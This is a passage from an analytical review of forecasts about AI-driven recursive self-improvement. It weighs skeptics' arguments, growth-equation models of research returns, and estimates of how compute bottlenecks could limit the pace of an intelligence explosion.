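Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks the feedback is real but far too weak to run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In terms of Yudkowsky's reactor, the loop's current k is roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A 10% improvement in AI would lead to another 1–2% through better research, and each further gain would be a tenth to a fifth of the one before, for a total of between 11% and 12.5%.

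Much of the evidence in Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) comes from OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher by agent use was spending more than $600 a day on AI agents at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. But Naam points out that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher and ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the relationship was steady, each doubling of tokens per researcher came with about 7% more experiments.

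This is good evidence that token counts exaggerate how much research AI is doing, but weaker evidence that AI contributes little. Agents might help researchers choose better experiments without increasing the number of experiments. Experiments also need chips, so a shortage could limit how many are run however good the agents were.

Naam also found that OpenAI's models needed human help on research tasks much shorter than he had expected from coding benchmarks. According to The Rundown AI, people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success charts, which makes the overall success rate hard to judge.

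The rest of Naam's case is that returns are diminishing. Training and "thinking time", the computation a model spends on a problem before it answers, both require ever more resources for the same gain. Anthropic has said that more powerful AI was key to maintaining the current pace of progress, and Naam infers that the research is getting harder. That seems right, but Anthropic's statement also implies that AI is already contributing a lot, since progress would otherwise have slowed. A steady pace therefore doesn't show that the feedback is weak.

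Naam argues that even fully autonomous AI researchers would face these diminishing returns, so full automation wouldn't guarantee an explosion. This is the strongest part of his case, but people still did much of the research when OpenAI and others collected the data behind his estimate, and the loop could get stronger as AI takes over more of the work. In the simple version of Davidson's model, automating another 1% of all the tasks speeds up research by about 2% when AI does half of them, and by about 11% when it does 90%. That fivefold difference, which assumes no change in how hard new ideas are to find, matches the lower end of the shortfall Naam estimated.

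METR's researchers, writing two months before Naam, couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least sure how much improvements in models speed up algorithmic progress, and they called their estimates very loose. Naam also calls his calibration tentative, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. His range of five to ten is therefore much less certain than it looks.

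Naam's argument in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating now looks weaker. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes a November report on Anthropic in which METR found that progress had sped up in late 2025 and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR relied on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability, so outsiders can't easily check this. But the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who doubt that an explosion is likely, also found an acceleration, with each unit of progress costing more than the last. Naam could still be right about the explosion, because a loop with a k of 0.5 would double the effect of every improvement without sustaining itself.

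In October, Naam examined whether sheer numbers of AI researchers could make up for diminishing returns. He found that running more agents at once helps to solve many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. If so, Davidson's 100 million AI researchers would take much longer than two weeks to do four million years of work. Naam is extrapolating from experiments to a billion agents, though, and nobody knows whether the same curve holds that far. Swarms have also had a prominent success, when a large number of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. It is hard to tell how much of that success came from the number of agents and how much from the model they ran on. Naam leaves open whether swarms can produce the conceptual breakthroughs that a self-sustaining loop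 might need.

### Research that is hard to score

Another objection is that AI can't yet do all of AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, point out that most tests of progress toward self-improvement use tasks where success is easy to verify. AI has improved rapidly on these tasks, but they see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results.

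This claim is about current AI. Kapoor and his colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with newer models. Narayanan has written separately that AI might soon overcome its limits in creativity and judgment. He doubts that an explosion would follow even then, because delegating tasks to AI, automating them, automating a whole process and making faster progress are different things.

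Narayanan's example is software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan expects the same in most other intellectual jobs. He predicts that people will hand over any task they understand well enough to specify and will do the work between those tasks themselves, which is hard to describe but still essential.

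How much this would slow AI research depends on how much work is left for people. In Davidson's simple calculation, research would go ten times faster even if people still did a tenth of the work. The software example suggests that people's share is larger than it looks from outside, or that it grows as AI produces more for them to review. Either would make a tenfold speedup much harder to reach.

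Narayanan adds that researchers can become more productive while their field slows down. He says this has already happened in science by most measures, and that AI could make it worse because everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. He suspects it is too early to tell whether this will affect AI companies.

Patel's replies are about whether AI research is really so hard to score. A reader who uses AI at work every day told Patel he saw nothing like the progress Patel had described. Patel largely agreed about present-day AI, but answered that AI only has to be good at AI research to set off an intelligence explosion. This reply succeeds, because a model's failures in an ordinary office are weak evidence of whether it could find a better way to train models.

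Patel replied to Cindy Wu that good measures of AI progress already exist, such as how many open mathematics problems an AI can solve, and that better methods spread from one task to others. Reasoning models, for example, work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers first got them to solve high-school mathematics and simple coding problems, and they are now useful in many other fields.

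This weakens the objection from the rejected papers, because a laboratory needs models that score better on tests, which it can check directly, rather than papers that reviewers like. But researchers can only use a score to judge whether an experiment worked. Somebody still has to decide which of many expensive experiments to run, and AI could be poor at this even if it were very good at improving a given score. So Patel has a good answer to the claim that AI research can't be checked, but not to the claim that people will remain the bottleneck.

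### Erdil's odds

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks an explosion is possible but unlikely in the next few years. He discussed this with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 27, 2026 episode of Patel's podcast. Patel put Erdil's probability of an explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert at around 20%. Erdil said "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo's figure was over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

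Erdil was much more skeptical before he gave these numbers. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) lists an April 2025 interview in which he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI in 2045 or later and found an intelligence explosion implausible.

Erdil says that he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a software-driven explosion. In this scenario, the supply of chips and data is fixed, apart from data that AI generates. Better AI would have to use those resources so much more efficiently that each advance kept speeding up the next through many factors of ten, giving something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to be confident in this. His position is therefore compatible with AI that speeds up research a good deal, or with an acceleration that stops after one or two factors of ten.

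Kokotajlo replied that AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He expects AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly as this happens. But he is partly assuming what Erdil doubts. If those weaknesses are what limits AI's usefulness in research, AI would have to overcome them before progress could accelerate much.

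METR's researchers considered several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, and the possibility that AI would gain abilities useful only for research. They didn't find overwhelming evidence for any of these. So there isn't enough evidence to expect an explosion with confidence or to dismiss one, which is consistent with either man's odds.

Erdil is not skeptical about AI's abilities in general. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. He thought it was too early to pause AI development, but he and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge and that either probability was high enough for society to need a serious plan.

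### Slow institutions

Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI to transform society. Their main argument is that, even after AI becomes very capable, the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's abilities will. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, had made a similar argument and counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

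In medicine, for example, AI might discover promising drugs very quickly, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and the need to check that the drugs are safe. The three researchers see this delay as open to change, and want to know how far computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. They also criticize people who protect existing institutions for their own sake, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

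Chief executives who predict a century of progress in a few years tend to assume that superintelligence could get around such obstacles. It might get around some of them, but a trial designed to follow patients for five years can't finish sooner unless somebody finds a reliable way to predict the result or regulators accept less evidence. The argument therefore holds up well as a forecast about medicine and much of the economy, at least while people and their institutions are still in charge.

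The argument that adoption will be slow holds up less well as a forecast about AI research, most of which happens inside a few companies that don't need anyone's approval to try a new training method. Patel's scenario, in which AI becomes excellent at AI research first, could happen before most of the economy had changed at all. Slow adoption may not protect people from harmful uses either, since someone planning a cyberattack doesn't have to wait for a regulator. Kapoor and his colleagues accept that AI is risky. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient rather than rely on alignment alone.

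### Danger without an explosion

Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essays on his blog, is agnostic about whether an explosion will happen but doubts that it matters as much as people think. In September he wrote that AI was already superhuman in many respects and would probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them. He said the AI of 2040 would "look godlike" whether or not there was an explosion in 2027. By November he increasingly doubted that AI safety discussions should center on whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion.

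Smith's point applies to the other skeptics' arguments as well as to the forecasts they criticize. Suppose that an AI able to help design a dangerous virus is eight years away at the current pace. An explosion might bring it within one year. But even if Naam is entirely right that the loop is weak, governments would still have to deal with that AI in eight years.

The speed of AI progress would still make a large difference to how well governments could prepare. Eight years is enough time to pass laws and stockpile vaccines, while one year might not be enough for either. But governments would have to test models directly for dangerous abilities as well as watch for signs of self-improvement, because a model might become able to help design a virus without any acceleration in AI research.

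## Whether returns to research are strong enough for runaway progress

Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time the software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more AI researchers, so the next improvement should come sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next one is harder. Progress runs away if the first effect outweighs the second, and otherwise fades. Economists have a standard model for comparing the two effects, and much of the argument about a software-driven intelligence explosion is about which numbers to put into it.

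### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies, and forecasters have since borrowed it for AI. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used it to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Its central equation is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

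A is software efficiency, meaning how much useful work AI does with a given amount of computation, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. L is research labor, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. It is easier to see what the exponents do after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate = δ L^λ / A^β

The parallel-effort exponent, λ, describes how much faster research goes when more people do it at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is normally below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

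The exhaustion exponent, β, describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve falls by 29% if β is 0.5 and by 45% if β is 0.85.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model always slows down, because A keeps rising and L doesn't. Jones attributes continued economic growth to a growing population. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, and that an automated workforce could grow that much within months or years.

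Once AI does all the research, the amount of labor depends on the chips and the software:

L = C·A

C is the compute that runs the AI researchers, which stays constant here. If efficiency doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much computation, so twice as many can run. Putting C·A in place of L gives:

growth rate = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Since δ and C don't change, the result depends on whether λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, then when efficiency doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 1.68, and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by 0.71. The product is 1.19, so the next doubling comes sooner. If β is 0.85 instead, the product is 0.93, so the next doubling takes longer.

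Forecasters usually express the returns to research effort as a ratio, r = λ/β. Roughly, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient, which quadruples the workforce, more than enough for the next doubling. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. So the diminishing returns that Ramez Naam emphasized don't rule out an explosion by themselves. The model already includes them, and the outcome depends on how steep they are.

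Here r always means the ratio λ/β. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses r for the exponent of A in the equation for dA/dt after automation, which is 1 + λ − β. The two are easy to confuse because both have a threshold of 1. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

### How quickly the pace changes

The growth rate after automation, g, rises or falls with A, and A itself grows at the rate g. So g changes by (λ − β)g² a year, which leads to this formula:

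g(t) = g0 / (1 − (λ − β) · g0 · t)

Here g0 is the growth rate at the moment of full automation and t is the number of years since then.

For example, suppose software efficiency is growing sixfold a year when AI takes over all the research, so g0 is the natural logarithm of 6, or about 1.79. Suppose also that λ is 0.75. The table gives the pace of progress, relative to the starting pace, for three values of β.

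| Time since full automation | β = 0.5 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.75 (r = 1) | β = 0.85 (r = 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.3 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 1 year | 1.8 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 18 months | 3.0 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 years | 9.6 | 1 | 0.74 |

With a β of 0.5, the pace is ten times higher after about two years, and the software is 10,000 times more efficient. Most of the acceleration comes in the last few months. With a β of 0.85, the pace halves in about 5.6 years. Efficiency still rises about a thousandfold in that time, so an explosion that slows down could bring a lot of progress.

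This example assumes that the pace doesn't jump when AI takes over, but it might. Suppose full automation immediately makes the research workforce ten times larger. With a λ of 0.75, progress would be 5.6 times faster from the first day. If β were 0.85, the pace would then halve within about a year, but efficiency would rise a thousandfold during that year, as much as it would in nearly four years at the old pace. So progress could be very fast for a year even if r is below 1, which rules out runaway growth.

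### Estimating r from the past

We can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. Over a period when research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three areas of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They work with Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. They used the number of papers published in each area as a proxy for research effort, and measured efficiency using existing estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a given level of performance had fallen. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), and 1.07 to 3.21 for language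 models.

Only the language-model interval is entirely above 1, and all three intervals are wide, partly because there is little data. The efficiency estimates are average growth rates, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that progress was steady. Paper counts also miss ideas from other areas, such as the "residual connections" commonly used in language models, which owe a lot to work in computer vision.

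Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate using OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while efficiency improved about threefold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight in research effort, based on its share of spending. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold. This method ignores academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r.

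Other problems may make the estimates too high. Chan and colleagues note that developers were rapidly increasing their computing power over the same period. Some apparent software progress may depend on that growth. The transformer, for example, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, r would therefore be lower. Ho and Whitfill also calculate that all their estimates fall below 1 if research needs more computing power for experiments as well as more labor.

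Computer chess has much better data, because engines have ratings that go back many years. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for chess at 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12, according to Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The central estimate is below 1 in the area with the best data, which counts slightly against an explosion. But chess programming is a small field, and its returns may not resemble those of research on large models.

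Taken together, these estimates make an r above 1 plausible, but they don't establish it.

### From r to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues base their claim that progress could be ten times faster within about a year and a half on Ho and Whitfill's estimates. In their supplementary material, they average the estimates for the three areas to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine to be safe. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on the recent pace of software progress, so all nine take 17 months.

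A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times faster, even though researchers sometimes get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number. A reliable ratio would help show whether progress accelerates, but not how soon, because the speed depends on λ minus β. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, the formula above gives a tenfold pace after about 15 months. If we keep r the same and lower λ to 0.75, it takes 28 months.

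The 17-month estimate may also be too long. It starts from the current pace and leaves out any jump at full automation, even though Chan and colleagues estimate elsewhere that OpenAI's chips could support the equivalent of millions of researchers. The estimate is useful for illustrating what an r of about 1.4 could mean, but it isn't precise enough to plan around.

AI improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips is only one possible feedback loop. AI could also improve chip design and manufacturing, and a richer economy could pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these links together. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. So an r below 1 for software alone wouldn't rule out an explosion across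 the wider economy, though the explosion would probably take longer.

Even above the threshold, the acceleration might be too slow to notice. The same economists warn in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the acceleration could take many decades to show if the feedback is only just strong enough. The formula for software also allows slow acceleration. With a λ of 0.75 and a β of 0.74, r is above 1, but a pace that starts at sixfold a year takes 28 years to double.

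### Too many researchers at once

The standard model has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. With a λ of 0.75, a million times more researchers would make progress about 32,000 times faster, and a large enough number could finish a decade of work in a few hours. Jones developed the model for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a year or two.

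*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Phil Trammell, 2026) illustrates the problem with a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to think of a change, make it and test it, and they might need several rounds before the factory made robots any faster. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

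Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, calls such tools "parallelization technology". In AI research, they include software that lets a team of AI agents divide up a project and combine the results. He adds them to the standard model as a separate input. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for coordinating them.

If r is above 1, the outcome now depends on how quickly that technology improves:

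- If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the explosion happens as in the standard model.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than AI software does, the explosion happens more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell's model also produces no explosion with fixed inputs if r is below 1. The historical estimates are therefore more useful for ruling out an explosion than for predicting one.

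AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy can start with everything its predecessor knew, without years of training, and copies can share code and experimental results. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

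Researchers could measure some of this now. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on a problem before they start repeating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

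### Explosions with and without an asymptote

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only about 19 months. Taken literally, the calculation implies that software would become infinitely good about two months after reaching the tenfold pace. On a graph, this would appear as a vertical asymptote.

Ord doubts that anybody in the field believes this will literally happen, and Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. But the asymptote still matters for how we think about the period before those limits. Ord showed in August 2026 that growth can stay faster than exponential without having an asymptote, although in the standard model it always has one.

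His first exception is an equation in which A grows at the rate A × log(A). This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew, because they learned from each other's work. The proportional growth rate would then be log(A), which has no upper limit, so A would eventually overtake every exponential but still be finite on any given date. An equation has an asymptote, meaning that A grows to infinity by a fixed date, only if the times taken by each small gain, all the way to infinity, add up to a finite total. That total is infinite for A × log(A) but finite for A^1.001.

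That exception matters little by itself, since few equations fall between the two. A much more important one arises because AI improves in rounds. Somebody designs a system, trains it and puts it to work on the next one. The generation time is the length of one round. If every round takes at least, say, a week, at most 52 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so ability at the end of the year is finite, however large the gains are.

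An asymptote therefore requires generation times to shrink toward zero quickly enough that their sum is finite. Ord takes an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the doublings instead took one year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter, and so on, they would still keep getting shorter, but the total time would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote.

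If infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, adding the same small amount in each round is enough to produce a vertical asymptote. The gains can even shrink, as long as their total has no limit.

Generation time is different from doubling time. If every round took three months but the gains kept getting larger, the doubling time would fall toward zero while the generation time stayed the same. Growth would eventually be faster than any exponential, but it would not reach infinity in a finite time.

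This is a problem for the tenfold estimate. By the ninth doubling, software quality would be doubling about every two weeks, but Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. To keep up, each new model would have to improve on the last by around six doublings. Developers could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving a model they had already trained, or by making training faster. It is unclear how much time either would save.

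Ord thinks each kind of improvement probably has a minimum time per round. Designing better tools around a model might take seconds, designing a better training process months, and developing a new way of making chips decades. The quick improvements cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so their gains would probably run out unless the slow ones also advanced. On this view, progress would accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, then settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off as the technology approached its limits.

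Growth could still be overwhelming without becoming infinite at a finite time. If an AI's ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on, it would be about 310 times higher after a year. Ord also points out that running AI research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, would fit a decade of progress into each year. His results are a reason to distrust forecasts of infinite growth on a fixed date, but only a weak reason to expect a manageable takeoff.

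They also limit what we can learn from measurements. Whether growth has an asymptote depends on the whole future relationship between A and its growth rate, but researchers see only a short stretch of it. An r above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, but r could fall later. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for training new models and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

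### More researchers or better ones

So far A has meant efficiency, and growth in A has meant more copies of the same AI researcher. Ord calls this a "labour explosion", since nothing in the equation becomes more intelligent. Economists prefer efficiency partly because intelligence has no natural unit. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly in a straight line on the usual rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because the rating scale is logarithmic.

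More researchers, or more copies of an AI, are not a good substitute for ability. Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Ho and Whitfill similarly doubt that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would have much effect on the world.

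In October 2026, Tadepalli distinguished two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research output it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. This distinction is slightly unusual because an AI that writes better code with the same compute counts as more efficient, not more capable.

Runaway progress in Tadepalli's model requires AI to become more efficient and to learn more research tasks, both fast enough. If AI can do only 90% of the tasks, making it more efficient helps less and less, because people still have to do the other 10%. If AI learns more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, so the effective number of AI researchers doesn't grow, while new ideas keep getting harder to find.

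Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and whether progress accelerates depends on the lower one. For efficiency, Tadepalli divided the logarithm of its annual growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of annual growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). This gives 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07, which is barely above the threshold.

The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli used the spread of lengths among 96 METR tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Excluding the progress that came from larger training runs, the capability version of r was 3.45.

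That estimate is probably too optimistic. It is based on the assumptions that only a task's length makes it hard to automate, and that real AI research has the same mix of task lengths as a set of test tasks. The open-ended research that Kapoor and his colleagues tested doesn't seem to fit these assumptions. Still, the estimate could fall by two-thirds and remain above 1.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different input values. Both versions of r were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. The 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is poor. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, and AI never automates all of the research in it. AI that chose research directions better than any person would count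 only as an efficiency gain, which may understate how much it would help.

Whether the simulations produce an explosion depends heavily on one input, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest. The estimates of this rate in Tadepalli's four sources range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest comes from researchers who retrained older designs and found that most of the gains since 2012 depended on using more compute. Chan and colleagues' figure of about sixfold a year is higher than all four, but it measures the cost of training a model, not of running one. Using sixfold in Tadepalli's calculation would raise the efficiency version of r from 1.07 to about 2.1.

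AI companies could narrow this range, because they know what their own models cost to train and run. Chan and colleagues also want them to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which would allow better estimates of r. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) notes that laboratories had released a lot of useful data in the previous six months, and points to a wish list of what they could publish next.

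## Whether compute and other bottlenecks hold the pace down

The growth equation in the previous section treats labor as the only thing research needs. But AI researchers also need chips, because they test most of their ideas by training models. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run ten experiments a day, and AI workers start designing a thousand a day. The other 990 will have to wait. The laboratory still gains something, because it can run the ten most promising designs. How much it gains depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

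### How well labor can stand in for chips

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is high, a laboratory short of chips can make up for it with more or better researchers. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra chips. A standard formula, here with equal weights on the two inputs, is:

F = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is useful research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labor. All three start at 1. When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2/(1/K + 1/L). If K stays at 1, F approaches 2 as labor grows without limit, so more labor can at most double research effort. When σ is 2, the formula becomes (½√K + ½√L)², which has no upper limit. With K still at 1, a hundredfold increase in labor raises F to (0.5 + 5)², or about 30. When σ is exactly 1, F is the square root of K times L.

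| Increase in labor, with chips fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

The speedup has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but the height of that ceiling depends heavily on σ. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 times when σ is 0.5, 16 times when σ is 0.8, and 512 times when σ is 0.9. A shortage of chips could therefore rule out endless acceleration and still allow a very large speedup.

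### Two readings of the same history

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the conditions for runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips depend on σ. If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, which is the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to be above 2, which is higher than Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. If σ is below 1, progress runs away only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

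They then tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If chips and researchers can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by using much more compute per researcher, and σ is the size of that response. The data are 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of each company's staff, wages, chip prices and research compute.

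When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute in raw operations, σ was 2.58, which means labor can replace chips very well. σ fell to −0.10 when they instead counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model each company could run. σ can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The results are opposite because the compute used to train frontier models has grown. Suppose a company's largest training run and its research compute both grow tenfold. Its researchers can run ten times as many raw operations. But if an experiment is informative only when it uses, say, 1% as much compute as the frontier model, each experiment also needs ten times as much compute, and the company can run no more of them than before. On the first reading, companies bought so many chips because chips were a cheap replacement for people. On the second,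 they had to keep buying chips just to run the same number of useful experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't let them run more, since the frontier model benefits from the algorithms as much as the experiments do.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of frontier-sized experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the estimate based on it "could be badly wrong". The other estimate, 2.58, fell to 0.89 when they calculated chip prices differently. They describe the two results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. Being below it would matter little at first, because the ceiling with equal weights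 would still be around 300-fold.

So a lot depends on whether researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Some methods might look useless until a developer tries them at great scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. In Whitfill and Wu's framework, learning to extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the size is equivalent to running a thousand times as many, so a workforce of AI researchers would have a strong reason to work on it.

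### What researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each copy thinking 30 times faster than a person, which would give the company 900 times more research labor. In this scenario, compute for experiments kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies ran on separate chips.

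Most of the five named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. One said that there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Their estimates of the overall effect still varied widely:

| Researcher | Progress that AI labor would compress | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years into 4–5 years | 2–2.5 times |
| 2 | 5 years into 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years into 3 years | 20 times |
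| 4 | 10 years into 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 times |
| 5 | 10 years into 1–2 years | 5–10 times |

Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times faster, with the speedup fading after that. Researcher 1 expected the speedup to grow, from 1.5 times over the first three years' worth of progress to three times over thirty years' worth.

All these speedups are far smaller than a 900-fold increase in labor. In the formula with equal weights, 900 times as much labor multiplies research effort by 2 if σ is 0.5, by 16 if σ is 0.9, and by 30 if σ is 1. The researchers' answers therefore fit a σ somewhat below 1. But the researchers may also have allowed for duplicated work, which the parallel-effort exponent λ covers, and then σ could be higher. One of them pointed out that engineers can slow a project down by giving each other more code to review.

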